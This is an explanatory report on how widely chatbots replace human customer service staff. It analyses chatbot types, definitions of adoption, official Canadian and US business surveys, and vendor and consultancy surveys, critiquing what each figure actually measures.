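# Chatbots in Place of Human Customer Service: How Widely They Are Used, What the Figures Measure, and What Is Gained and Lost

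## What is a customer service chatbot, and what counts as replacing a person?

A customer service chatbot is software that converses with a company's customers on its behalf, in writing or by voice. Companies put chatbots on their websites, in their apps, on messaging services and at the start of phone calls. Customers ask them questions they would otherwise take to an employee, such as where an order is, why a payment failed or how to change a booking. Wahde and Virgolin (2022), in *Conversational Agents*, reserve "chatbot" for programs that make casual conversation and call a program that finds someone a flight a "task-oriented agent", though they acknowledge that many authors use "chatbot" for both. Regulators and businesses mostly use it for both too. "AI agent" is a narrower term for a chatbot that can also act in a company's systems, for example by issuing a refund.

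The same few sectors come up repeatedly because they receive many similar questions. People ask online retailers about late orders and returns, banks and insurers about cards, payments and claims, telecoms companies about bills, and airlines and hotels about changed plans. They ask software companies about passwords and set-up, health providers about appointments, and public bodies about forms and entitlements. Researchers have also used these sectors to test AI agents. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) lists the tools for tests in retail, air travel and telecoms; the telecoms agent can look up a customer's bills, check how much data a line has used and add more.

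### Three kinds of system under one name

*Orchestration-Free Customer Service Automation* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's history from telephone menus through intent recognition to language models, all of which are still in use.

The oldest kind is a scripted menu. The telephone version, a recording that tells callers to press 1 for billing, became cheap and common in the 2000s. The written version offers buttons or looks for keywords, then follows a decision tree to a reply written in advance. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates household finance, calls these "rule-based" chatbots in its 2023 review, *Chatbots in consumer finance*. Its example is a bank chatbot with a set list of options, such as checking a balance or making a payment. Bots of this sort spread after Facebook opened its Messenger app to them in April 2016. Rosenberg (2016),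 in *How To Build Bots for Messenger*, suggested using them for weather updates, hotel confirmations and receipts. These bots answer instantly if the customer's problem is on the menu, but otherwise they tend to show the menu again.

In the next kind of chatbot, the customer types freely, and the software sorts the message into one of a fixed list of purposes, which engineers call intents. Each intent, such as "Billing Issue" or "Order Status" (the examples in *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?*, 2025), has its own procedure. The list can be long even for a single bank. Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders*, published 13,083 banking queries sorted into 77 intents. A request for help finding a lost card belongs under one intent, and a question about whether a card still works after being found belongs under another, although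 the two messages share most of their words. With all the training examples, the best classifiers in that study picked the right intent about 93 or 94 times in 100. With only ten examples per intent, which is closer to what a company has when it starts, the best were right about 85 times in 100.

If the system picks the wrong intent, it starts the customer on the wrong procedure. Requests that fit no intent caused more trouble. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) tested classifiers on 150 intents and found that they did well on requests that fit one of them but had difficulty flagging requests that fit none. When a chatbot fails to flag such a request, the customer gets a fluent answer to a different question. Intent systems spread in the second half of the 2010s, when Capital One launched its chatbot Eno (2017)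 and Bank of America announced Erica (2018).

The newest kind runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, and does not need a list of intents. The model's general training covers little about any one shop's returns policy, so companies connect it to their own help pages and customer records, which it searches before replying. US banks began announcing such chatbots around 2022, including Wells Fargo's Fargo. *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (2025) describes the basic type as taking in messages and returning text, without being able to affect anything outside the conversation. AI agents, the most recent of these chatbots, can also take actions outside it. In December 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, enabled the agents in its customer service product to process refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches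 AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank's comparison of an old and a new chatbot for questions about its referral programme, which pays customers a bonus for bringing in a friend. The old bot combined the two older designs. Classifiers and keyword rules chose a branch of a decision tree, and each branch ended in a look-up or a prewritten text, so extending the bot meant maintaining the links between branches by hand. The new bot is a language model with seven look-up tools, which it can use in whatever order suits the case. Over eight days the bank randomly assigned customers to one of the two bots, with about 17,500 conversations for each. Reviewers checked some of the conversations and found at least one error in 25.9% of the old bot's and 9.3% of the new bot's.

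This bank would have said it used a chatbot both before and after the change, so a figure from 2019 is hard to compare with one from 2026. A firm that reported using a chatbot in 2019 almost certainly had a menu or an intent list, while one that does so in 2026 may have anything from a 2016-style menu to an agent that pays out refunds. A rise between the two years can reflect both more firms using chatbots and better software, and the figure can stay flat even if the software has changed completely.

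### One late parcel

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that a parcel has not come. The message opens a contact, meaning one approach by a customer to a company about an issue, through any channel. A menu would offer a button for orders, while an intent system would first have to file the message under order status. An AI agent can be given a full set of written rules, as in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test built around an imaginary shop simplified from real ones.

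The agent must first identify the customer by finding their account by email address, or by name and postcode, even if the customer has already given an account number. It may then look up the order and report the items, the status and perhaps a tracking number. Before it cancels, changes, returns or exchanges anything, it must list the details and get an explicit yes.

These powers are nearly useless for a late parcel, though, because the rules generally allow the agent to act only on orders that are pending or delivered, not in transit. The agent can do little more than pass on the tracking number. If the record wrongly shows the parcel as delivered, the agent could start a return, but the customer would then receive an email with instructions for returning a parcel they don't have.

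A customer who wants the money back now therefore needs a person. Handing the conversation from the chatbot to a person is called escalation, and companies set the conditions for it. Yao and colleagues' agent must hand over if the request lies outside its permitted actions, and only then. Read literally, this rule gives a customer who simply prefers a human no right to one. The chatbot at the bank also hands over when a customer asks for an operator or rejects its explanation. California has begun to set conditions by law. From 1 January 2027, a business there must try to connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes or call back, as PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports.

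If the chatbot doesn't hand the conversation over to a person, the customer has either read the tracking number and felt reassured, or given up. The shop's log can look the same in both cases.

### Six things "adoption" can mean

An adoption share is the percentage of some group that has or uses a chatbot, and the number means nothing until someone names the group. Claims that companies have "adopted" chatbots can refer to any of six states of affairs, and the group changes along the way:

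1. The firm has bought or built a chatbot (a share of firms).
2. The firm offers it to customers (again a share of firms).
3. Customers use it (a share of customers, or of contacts).
4. The chatbot contains the conversation, which ends without passing to a person (a share of chatbot conversations).
5. The chatbot resolves the problem, and the customer does not need to come back about it (a share of problems).
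6. The firm needs fewer staff (a share of jobs or working hours).

The share of firms that use chatbots can be calculated by counting every firm equally (a firm-weighted share) or by weighting each firm by its number of employees (an employment-weighted share). If one firm with 900 employees has a chatbot and nine firms with ten employees each do not, the firm-weighted share is 10% and the employment-weighted share is 91%.

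A firm on one step may not reach the next. The bank's team tried four new versions of its chatbot on live customers for nine days and kept one; a firm that stops at such a trial has built a chatbot without making it part of its service. Customers may also not use a chatbot that a firm offers, as when shoppers close its pop-up without reading it. According to Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents*, the manual for the statistics in its chatbot-building product, a session starts when the chatbot sends a customer an unprompted message, and is classed as "unengaged" until the customer takes part.

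In an ordinary escalation, the customer uses the chatbot but the chatbot does not contain the contact. Microsoft distinguishes three kinds: handovers the company planned, such as for any money transfer of more than $25,000; handovers after repeated failures; and handovers the customer demanded. It records an escalation whether or not an employee then picks up, so the count does not show that the customer reached anyone. Deflection is a looser term than containment and covers any contact that never reaches staff because the company sent the customer to self-service. A good help page can therefore deflect contacts without a chatbot.

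The gap between containment and resolution is the one customers notice. The CFPB collected complaints about "doom loops", in which a chatbot repeats itself and gives the customer no way to reach an employee. One customer with a credit card payment due that day got stuck in a loop with the virtual assistant and expected a late fee. If such a customer gives up, the conversation still counts as contained. Some measures of resolution also miss the failure, because they count a customer's silence as success. Stoianov and colleagues track repeat contact separately. Their new chatbot closed 80.8% of conversations without an operator, while the rate of repeat contact within 48 hours was 28.9%. Some of those customers may have come back about something else, but probably not all.

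The same trial suggests why solving problems by chatbot does not reduce staffing proportionately. The share of conversations that reached an operator nearly halved, from 36.7% to 19.2%, but operator time per customer fell by only 30.4%, most likely because the chatbot took the quick cases and left the slow ones. Saving hours also doesn't necessarily lead to job cuts, since a company can use the time to shorten queues or serve a growing number of customers. Stoianov and colleagues did not assess what happened to employment. A company can also dismiss staff on the basis of containment alone, even if customers' problems go unsolved.

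### Replacing a person or helping one

A chatbot replaces a person when it does work that a person would otherwise have done, which can be hard to establish. A customer who asks a chatbot about a parcel at two in the morning might otherwise have opened the tracking page, waited, or never got in touch. In those cases, the chatbot handled a conversation without taking any work from an employee. The number of chatbot conversations is therefore an upper limit on the number of human conversations that chatbots replaced. The actual number depends on what those customers would have done instead.

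In augmentation, software helps an employee who still deals with the customer. According to the CFPB, Morgan Stanley was testing a language model in 2023 that fed scripts to its financial advisers. Many companies use both augmentation and substitution. At the cosmetics group L'Oréal, advisers used to spend ten minutes clicking through about 15 screens to issue a discount code, and now they type a prompt. Shoppers at two of its brands, YSL Beauty and Kiehl's, track their orders themselves. The advisers' tool is augmentation, while the order tracking is substitution whenever the shopper would otherwise have asked an adviser. A company using either could correctly answer yes to a survey question about "AI in customer service".

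Augmentation can also shrink a workforce. PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports a reduction in the time spent on each case. At that rate, an adviser could handle nearly three times as many cases in a day. Unless the number of cases grew to match, the company would need fewer advisers, even if no customer used a chatbot.

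## What share of businesses use one, by official count, and in which sectors?

In Canada, about one business in twenty used a chatbot in the year to spring 2026. In information and cultural industries, which include telecoms companies and publishers, about one in five did. Few official figures measure chatbot use this directly. The US Census Bureau surveys far more firms, but it asks about artificial intelligence in general, and its most recent detailed questionnaire has no separate question about chatbots. For many sectors, official figures therefore show only an upper limit on chatbot use or the rate of AI use in general.

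### The Canadian count

Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) reports that 19.2% of businesses had used AI to produce goods or deliver services over the previous 12 months, up from 12.2% in the 2025 survey and 6.1% in 2024. Of the businesses that had used AI, 28.2% reported using "virtual agents or chat bots", the third most common use after data analytics and text analytics. The survey ran from 1 April to 6 May 2026 and used a random sample of 21,105 businesses, stratified by region, industry and size, of which 9,251 (about 44%) responded.

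That 28.2% is a percentage of the businesses that use AI, but it is easy to misquote because the agency's table gives its columns in "percent of businesses". The share of all businesses is 5.4% (28.2% of 19.2%).

The same calculation for 2025 gives 3.0%, so the share nearly doubled in a year. About three-quarters of the rise came from more businesses using AI. Chatbots became only a little more common among the businesses that used it.

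Large businesses are much more likely to use chatbots than very small ones. Of businesses with 100 or more employees, 27.8% used AI and 50.5% of those used a chatbot, which makes 14.0% of all businesses that size. Of businesses with one to four employees, 19.9% used AI, but mostly for other purposes. Their most common applications were data analytics, followed by text analytics at 29.4% of AI users. Chatbots ranked lower, so at most 5.9% of all businesses this small used one. Firms with three employees rarely handle thousands of customer inquiries, a volume at which automation may be valuable, according to *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026), a commentary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

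Chatbots were most common among businesses three to ten years old, at 7.4%, compared with 3.9% of businesses in their first two years and 4.7% of those over 20 years old. The youngest businesses were still more likely than the oldest to use AI overall (21.7% against 15.0%). These groups of respondents are small, so differences of about a percentage point may be noise.

Information and cultural industries had the highest share of businesses using a chatbot, at 21.5% (42.3% used AI, and 50.9% of those used a chatbot). In finance and insurance, 40.4% of businesses used AI. Their most common applications were text analytics and large language models, each used by 38.8% of those businesses. Chatbots were no more common than these, so at most 15.7% of all finance and insurance businesses used one. The equivalent maximum for professional, scientific and technical services is 14.3%. In wholesale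 trade, the maximum is 7.9%, the share of businesses that reported using AI for anything.

### What the Canadian question catches and misses

The category in the Canadian question is "virtual agents or chat bots", with no condition about who uses them, so an assistant that only answers employees' questions about holiday entitlement would count. Some firms may also have said yes because their staff use ChatGPT. In this respect, 5.4% is too high as a measure of customer service chatbots.

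The figure may also be too low. It includes chatbots only as an application of AI, and a shop owner whose chatbot is a scripted menu may reasonably think it involves no AI. Other firms rent a chatbot as part of a larger software package without knowing what runs it. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) warns that respondents to the American survey may likewise use AI embedded in a supplier's systems without knowing it.

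Firms may also interpret the phrase "to produce goods or deliver services" differently. A bank that answers customers by chatbot is plausibly delivering a service with AI. A furniture maker that does the same might answer no, because it doesn't use AI to make furniture. The Canadian results don't show how many firms reasoned this way, but when the Census Bureau changed a very similar phrase, the effect was large.

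### The American survey

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey goes to about 1.2 million employers, in six panels of about 200,000. According to the Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026), each panel gets the questionnaire every 12 weeks for a year, so the Bureau can publish results every two weeks. Since September 2023 the Bureau has asked firms whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025 the question covered using AI "in producing goods or services", and it has since covered using AI "in any of its business functions".

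The rate rose from 10% in September 2025 to 17.3% in November, mostly because the question's wording changed (Goldschlag 2026, *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*). In a shorter article, Goldschlag illustrates the difficulty of defining "use" with a business that has automated only its customer service. Such a business may not use AI in the same sense as one whose products depend on it, and it could fairly have answered no to the old question.

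Statistics Canada uses the older, narrower wording. If a broader question raised its chatbot share in the same proportion as it raised the American rate of AI use, the share would go from 5.4% to about 9%. That is only a guess, because the firms a broader question adds may use AI mainly for marketing copy and bookkeeping.

AI use among American firms has continued to rise under the new wording. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts it at 19.8% of firms in the two weeks to 3 May 2026. TechInformed, citing a Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper, reported just over 21% for the second quarter. Both figures cover AI used for any purpose, so neither measures chatbot adoption.

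The Bureau asked about chatbots once, in a 13-question supplement on AI that ran from December 2023 to February 2024. Bonney and colleagues report that 21.6% of AI-using firms chose virtual agents from a list of 17 technologies and applications, second to marketing automation at 28.4%. At the end of February 2024, 5.4% of firms used AI, which implies that a little over 1% of American firms had a chatbot or virtual agent. This estimate is rough because the question about technologies covered the previous six months and the AI rate only two weeks.

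Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, put the share of EU enterprises with a chatbot at 2% in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. That is higher than the American figure from four years later, most likely because the two offices surveyed different firms and asked them different questions. Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees. Most American firms are that small, and firms of that size seldom need a chatbot.

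### The question that replaced it

The Census Bureau dropped the list of applications from its second supplement, which ran from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026. It told the White House budget office, which approves its questionnaires, that it wanted clearer concepts and better answers. The new questionnaire, the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), instead lists 15 business functions, including customer service, and asks whether the firm used AI in each during the last six months. A later question asks what employees use generative AI to help with, and the options include "customer support."

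Neither answer measures chatbot use separately. A firm whose AI only sorts incoming emails or transcribes calls can answer yes to the first question, and the second is explicitly about augmentation.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses answered during the supplement, a response rate of around 10%. Among firms that used AI, the most common functions were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Customer service was not in the top three, so at most 41% of AI-using firms used AI for it.

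That is hard to convert into a share of all firms. The headline rate during the supplement was 18%, and 41% of 18% is about 7%. But the same calculation for sales and marketing, 52% of 18%, gives only 9% of all firms, while Garcia Luna gives about 15%. This is probably because the two figures cover different periods. The question about functions covers six months and the headline question two weeks, so the functions question would include firms that had used AI in the autumn but not in the latest fortnight. If 15% of all firms are 52% of the users, then users were about 29% of firms, and the ceiling for customer service is about 12%, which includes all back-office tools as well as chatbots.

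Bonney and colleagues summarise these results on a poster that lists AI adoption as highest in "Information (51)", in professional, technical and scientific services "(54)" and in finance "(52)". The numbers in brackets appear to be codes from the North American Industry Classification System, the official list of industries, rather than percentages. The 2024 paper by Bonney and colleagues uses the same codes for the same sectors. The Census Bureau also put AI use in May 2026 at 39.7% in information and 33.9% in finance, well below 51 and 52.

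Misreading the codes as percentages would be hard to spot from the numbers alone, because they look like real rates of AI use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives a range of 50% to 60% in its abstract for very large firms in these three sectors. The misreading would therefore attribute to a whole sector a rate that only its biggest firms have reached.

### Why one survey finds 18% and another 78%

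The difference between large firms and all firms also explains some of the widest gaps between surveys. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board note, compares two results from late 2025. The Census Bureau found that about 18% of firms used AI in December, while the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which surveys business executives, found 78% in November.

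The Census figure counts every firm equally, while the Atlanta figure weights firms by employment to estimate the share of the workforce employed at firms that use AI. Weighting by employment raises the rate because large firms use AI more and employ most workers. American firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of workers, while those with fewer than 50 are 95% of firms and employ about 27%.

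Weighting by employment accounts for only 14 points of the 60-point gap between the Census Bureau's figure and the Atlanta Fed's. With that weighting, the Census Bureau's figure is 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. That is still 46 percentage points below the Atlanta Fed's 78%. Even when the Atlanta Fed counts each firm in its sample equally, it gets 69.4%.

Allen considers sampling and the unit of analysis the most important sources of the difference. Only 38% of firms in the Atlanta sample have fewer than 50 employees, compared with 90% in the Census sample, which helps explain why the Atlanta rate is so high even when each firm counts equally. But weighting by employment should remove much of the effect of firm size from both surveys. The gap that remains suggests that the questions and the respondents matter more than Allen's ranking implies.

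Allen discusses both. The Atlanta Fed gives executives a list of seven kinds of technology, including robotics, autonomous vehicles, data processing with machine learning and text generation with language models. The list probably prompts people to remember uses that a single yes-or-no question about the past two weeks would miss. Executives may also feel some pressure to say their firm uses AI. The Census form, on the other hand, may go to someone in accounts who doesn't know what the IT department has bought.

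Around 10% or 11% of Census respondents said in late 2025 that they did not know whether their firm used AI. The Bureau keeps them in the denominator, so the rate in effect treats them as non-users. They tend to work at bigger firms. In the 2023–24 survey, firms whose respondents did not know had 49 employees on average, compared with 34 for firms that used AI and 19 for firms that did not. Including them therefore lowers the employment-weighted rate more than the firm-weighted one, and may account for part of the 46 points.

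The Census Bureau received about 20,000 responses in each two-week period, compared with the Atlanta Fed's 1,032, but the larger sample doesn't settle which survey to believe. The Census response rate fell from about 16% in the first supplement to around 10% in the second. The Bureau's weights adjust for non-response, but they can't fully correct for it if firms that use AI are more or less likely to respond than other firms of the same size and sector.

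Allen recommends the Census survey for measuring how many businesses use AI, which seems right because its rate is firm-weighted. The Atlanta figure is better for estimating how many workers are at firms that use some AI. Neither is designed to count customers. Someone who banks with a national bank and flies with a major airline deals mostly with firms in the top 1% by size, so an employment-weighted share is probably closer to what customers encounter than a firm-weighted one, though it doesn't show whether they use the chatbot.

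Chatbot figures also depend on whether they are weighted by employment. The only official figures that allow the comparison are from early 2024, when American firms that used AI employed nearly 9% of workers. Of the workers at those firms, 22.7% were at firms with virtual agents. Firms with virtual agents therefore employed about 2% of the workforce, though they made up only a little over 1% of all firms. Most of the difference arose because large firms were more likely to use AI. Among AI users, large firms were hardly more likely than small ones to have a chatbot. In Canada, by 2026, large firms that used AI were far more likely than small ones to have a chatbot. It is unclear from the two surveys whether this reflects a change over time or a difference between the countries.

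### Sector by sector

The sectors that use AI most are much the same in both countries. Information comes first, with finance and professional services close behind, and construction and agriculture are near the bottom. Only about 14% of American retailers used AI for anything in May 2026, which is below the national rate and surprising, since late orders and returns are the standard examples of what a chatbot can handle. Most retailers are small, and many sell in person to customers who can ask the staff. A large online shop is a very different business, but it counts as only one retailer.

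Some of the largest companies are missing from the American sector rates. Bonney and colleagues explained in 2024 that the Census Bureau surveys whole companies and, to avoid double counting, does not assign a company that operates in several sectors to any of them. Such companies appear only in the national rate, so a retailer that also runs a bank would be in neither retail nor finance. Since large firms use AI more, the sector rates probably understate its use among the companies that most people deal with.

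The sector rates are also less precise than the national one. Goldschlag gives standard errors of about one to three percentage points, so a two-point difference between sectors may be due to sampling error. The Bureau withholds some figures in finer breakdowns to protect confidentiality, which is why about 28% of the state-level observations are missing.

The official categories do not match the industries people usually associate with customer service. Telecoms companies are in information, along with publishers and broadcasters. Airlines are in transportation with hauliers, and hotels share a category with restaurants. The American survey covers only private employers, so it leaves out public bodies, which also use chatbots to serve the public.

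In the table, the Canadian column shows chatbot use, while the American columns show AI use for any purpose, not just chatbots. Each percentage is a share of all businesses in the sector, whether or not they use AI, and counts each business equally, whatever its size. "At most" marks an upper limit calculated from the published rates, and the true share may be far lower. A dash means that Statistics Canada's analysis gives no figure from which to calculate a limit.

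| Sector | Businesses using a chatbot, Canada, 12 months to April–May 2026 | Businesses using AI in any function, US | Date of US figure | Source of US figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sectors | 5.4% | 19.8% | May 2026 | Census Bureau |
| Information (in Canada, with cultural industries) | 21.5% | 39.7% | May 2026 | Census Bureau |
| Finance and insurance | at most 15.7% | 33.9% | May 2026 | Census Bureau |
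| Professional, scientific and technical services | at most 14.3% | about 33% | December 2025 | Allen |
| Retail | – | about 14% | May 2026 | Census Bureau |
| Wholesale | at most 7.9% | 13% | December 2025 | Allen |
| Real estate, rental and leasing | – | 24% | December 2025 | Allen |
| Health care | – | about 20% | November 2025 to February 2026 | Garcia Luna |
| Manufacturing | – | about 12% | November 2025 to February 2026 | Garcia Luna |
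| Accommodation and food services | – | 8% | December 2025 | Allen |
| Transportation | – | under 10% | November 2025 to February 2026 | Garcia Luna |
| Construction | at most 9.2% | under 10% | November 2025 to February 2026 | Garcia Luna |
| Agriculture | at most 4.5% | under 10% | November 2025 to February 2026 | Garcia Luna |

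## What do service managers and customers report in surveys?

About one in twenty Canadian businesses had a chatbot in spring 2026, according to the official count. At almost the same time, 85% of respondents to Salesforce's *State of Service* survey said their organisation used AI. Both figures can be right, because surveys of service managers reach only organisations with a customer service department, which are mostly large. These surveys also usually ask about AI in general, so a company can answer yes if it is only running a trial or its software only helps staff. Customers report much lower use. In a survey by the research and advisory firm Gartner (2026), 7% of people had used a chatbot or digital assistant the last time they needed help from a company.

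### Asking people who already work in customer service

Salesforce, which sells customer service software, including AI agents, surveyed 3,075 "service professionals" in 13 countries between 9 March and 4 April 2026. They came from an outside panel and did not know that Salesforce was behind the survey, which should limit any wish to please the sponsor. All of them worked in customer service, 41% as leaders, 39% as representatives and 20% in operations. The survey therefore leaves out firms without service staff, such as a furniture maker whose owner answers the phone, while official counts include many such firms. About 80% of the respondents worked at organisations with more than 300 employees, but fewer than 1% of firms in the United States are that big.

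The percentages are also shares of the people surveyed, although the report presents them as shares of "service organizations". If two representatives at the same bank both said yes, the bank would count twice.

The 2025 edition of Salesforce's *State of Service* lists the answers respondents could give about predictive, generative and agentic AI. For each type, they could say that their organisation used it now, expected to use it within two years or within five, or did not expect to use it, or that they didn't know. These options did not include chatbots as a separate type or an answer for companies still testing AI. A company testing an AI agent on a few hundred customers would probably choose "Use now", just as it would say yes in a survey that made "using or piloting" a single answer.

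A company whose AI never deals with customers could also count as a user of AI agents. Salesforce uses "agentic" for AI that takes actions by itself, and its examples include giving real-time guidance and working with representatives on difficult cases. Two of the five leading uses of AI agents in 2025 were summarising conversations and finding information for representatives and technicians.

The 2026 figures can be roughly corrected for this. Of all respondents, 66% said their organisation had AI agents, and 77% of those organisations used them both with customers and internally. So at least 51% had an agent that dealt with customers, and the share could be as high as 66% if the others used theirs only with customers. Even 51% is more than three times the Canadian figure of 14% for chatbots at businesses with 100 or more employees, so staff tools and company size explain only part of the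 gap. Much of the rest is probably because the survey covered only organisations with a service department, which a mine or a building contractor with 200 employees may not have.

Salesforce also reports that the use of AI agents rose from 39% to 66% in a year, but the two surveys had quite different samples. The 2025 survey covered 6,500 people in 40 countries, including technicians who visit customers, while the 2026 survey covered 13 countries and lists no technicians. It is also unclear how the 2026 sample divides between countries. The numbers in its country table add up to 3,450, not 3,075. The percentages beside them fit a total of about 6,500, the size of the 2025 sample, so Salesforce seems to have reused the old table. Use of AI agents very likely rose, but the 27-point difference is not a reliable measure of the increase.

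Few surveys of this kind ask about chatbots by name. CMSWire, a trade publication for people who work on websites and customer experience, published one that does. In *What 2025 Data Tells Us About the Future of Chatbots in CX*, Nicastro (2025) reports that 51% of respondents used chatbots, the first time a majority had done so. But chatbots ranked twelfth in use among the technologies listed, and 19% of respondents made them an investment priority.

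The same article gives many more percentages from what it describes as the opinions of 396,226 customer experience leaders in the US. Software built profiles of these people from a year of online discussions, without surveying them, and some of the results are strange. For instance, it reports that 0% of leaders are interested in chatbots for their round-the-clock availability, which is one of the most obvious advantages a chatbot has over a person. The ordinary survey is much better evidence, despite its far smaller sample.

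### Why one figure fell from 95% to 54%

*When the hype fades, reality hits* (2026), by the Munich consultancy Roland Berger, gives the clearest example of how much survey answers depend on what managers take "AI" to mean. In it, 54% of respondents said they used AI in customer service, compared with around 95% in the previous year's survey.

The consultancy carried out the newer survey with Potloc, a market research company, between November 2025 and March 2026. More than 550 people took part: 150 in the Americas, 200 in Europe and 200 in Asia. They were heads of customer service or other managers with a say in its decisions, and all worked at companies with at least 250 employees.

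Roland Berger attributes the fall mainly to companies defining AI more narrowly. Many no longer count software that was closer to ordinary automation. A manager who called a scripted menu AI in 2025 may have stopped calling it that, and customers would then have noticed no change. The report also says that some companies ended trials or dropped applications because they saved too little money or proved hard to expand, which would be a real decline in use. Companies most often dropped software that guesses a customer's mood, which 24% stopped using over the past year.

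The report does not estimate how much each of these causes contributed to the 41-point fall. Different people answered in the two years, so a change in the sample may also explain part of it. The narrower definition still seems the most likely main cause. Salesforce found that general AI use rose from 69% to 85% over roughly the same period, which would be unlikely if companies had been abandoning AI on that scale, even with a changed sample.

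The 54% still includes tools for staff. Roland Berger divides it into AI that assists employees (44%), conversational self-service (39%) and AI that handles a case from beginning to end (17%). These add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of the companies that use AI, which would make them about 24%, 21% and 9% of all respondents. On that reading, about 30% of these fairly large companies had AI that dealt with customers directly. The report's list of uses gives a similar figure, with 53% of the AI users, or 29% of all respondents, having automated written communication with customers.

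AI had become a main point of contact with customers for 52% of the AI users in financial services, 49% in retail and consumer goods, 48% in transport, 35% in energy, and 35% in technology, media and telecoms. The low figure for technology and telecoms is surprising, because official counts put the information sector first. But fewer than 300 respondents used AI. If they were spread evenly over the five sectors, each percentage would have a margin of error of more than ten points either way. The report's text also gives retail as the highest sector, while its table shows financial services ahead.

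Roland Berger sells advice on adopting AI in customer service, and its report ends by inviting readers to get in touch. The firm predicts that adoption will reach 65% in 2027 and come close to 100% by 2030. In the survey, 76% said they planned to introduce AI within 12 months. If that is a share of the companies without AI, as the report's summary suggests, those plans would take adoption to about 89% in 2027. Roland Berger's forecast is 24 points lower, so it evidently doesn't expect most of these companies to introduce AI that soon.

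Managers also have reasons to overstate their current use of AI. In October 2025, Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 customer service leaders, and 91% reported pressure from their executives to implement AI. A manager under that pressure may be inclined to describe a small trial as adoption, even in an anonymous survey, though no one has measured how many do.

### Zendesk's sector figures

Zendesk, which sells customer service software and chatbots, has published figures by sector on returns and budgets (Krauser, 2026, *AI is becoming more evolved and seamless, but how is it impacting customer experience*). They don't supply the breakdown by sector that is missing from the official statistics. In financial services, 86% of leaders reported a positive return on their spending on customer experience, compared with 84% in technology, 74% in manufacturing, 73% in healthcare and 72% in retail. That spending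 also includes staff, training and websites, so a bank could be counted in the 86% without having a chatbot. In financial services, 81% of leaders expected to increase their budget for AI and chatbots, compared with 67% across all sectors.

The figures are also much older than the article's date suggests. Krauser dates the article January 2026 and credits a report called "CX Trends 2026: The Rise of Immersive Experiences", but that subtitle comes from Zendesk's *CX Trends 2023* (2023). The older report has the same overall averages and the same sample of nearly 3,700 consumers and nearly 4,800 business respondents. According to its press release, *Immersive CX is the new way to win and keep customers* (2023), Zendesk surveyed them in July and August 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. The figures therefore reflect views of the menus and intent systems that came before language-model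 chatbots, although readers in 2026 would take them for the latest view of those chatbots.

The 2026 article also reports that 77% of customers find chatbots helpful for simple issues, but Zendesk's original figure covers only consumers who often interact with support. That group presumably includes fewer people who tried a chatbot once and gave up.

The 2026 report *Building competitive edge with contextual intelligence*, from Zendesk, which sells AI agents, is based on a survey of more than 6,000 consumers and 5,000 service leaders and staff in 22 countries. Many of its percentages record how many leaders agree with a statement. For example, 85% say that AI agents that remember past conversations are the key to personalised service. Such agreement is weak evidence of what a company has installed, because managers can believe in a product their company doesn't have.

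### What customers did the last time they needed help

Managers seem to be poor judges of how customers feel about chatbots. In the Roland Berger survey, managers said that 80% of customers reacted positively to AI bots. In Salesforce's survey, 65% of service professionals said their customers fully trusted AI. Salesforce compares this with a survey by the research firm Metrigy, in which fewer than 44% of consumers trusted AI to handle their customer service needs.

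The most useful recent survey of customers is Gartner's, which produced the 7% figure. In February and March 2026, Gartner asked 3,566 private and business customers about their most recent service interaction, so the results don't rely on people's general impressions of how often they use chatbots. The 7% who had used a company's chatbot or digital assistant amount to about 250 people.

Customers were about three times as likely to have used an outside AI tool, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, as the company's own chatbot, which implies that roughly one in five used an outside tool. In results from the same survey, Gartner (2026) reports that the use of outside tools nearly doubled in a year, while the use of companies' own chatbots has not changed significantly since 2022. Companies began using language models in customer service during that period, so better software has not yet led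 more customers to choose the company's chatbot.

A customer whose router has stopped working can ask ChatGPT what the flashing light means and may never contact the telecoms company. If the advice works, the company may credit its own chatbot or help pages for the drop in contacts. But outside tools usually can't see a customer's account. According to Eric Keller, the analyst Gartner (2026) interviewed about the results, people who begin with an outside tool still come to the company for transactions, account details and harder problems. The same customer can therefore use both, so the "three times" figure does not mean that a fifth of customers solved their problem without the company.

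Among the customers, 49% said they would have accepted help from a chatbot if the company had offered it. Keller attributes the gap between 49% and 7% to bad experiences, arguing that people who have been misunderstood by a chatbot choose another channel next time. That is plausible, but the wording of the answer suggests that part of the gap exists because some customers were dealing with companies that had no chatbot, or none they could find. The published results don't separate these customers from those who saw a chatbot and avoided it. Customers can also say yes to a hypothetical chatbot without having to use it, so 49% is best treated as an upper limit on demand.

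Only 27% said they would try a chatbot again after a negative experience. Gartner calls this a "leaky bucket", because each failure would drive away people who might have used a later, better version. If the other 73% had all stayed away, use should have been shrinking for years, but it has stayed level. Either new users have been replacing those who left, or many people go back despite what they say. Customers sometimes have little choice, such as when the chatbot is the first thing they see on a company's website.

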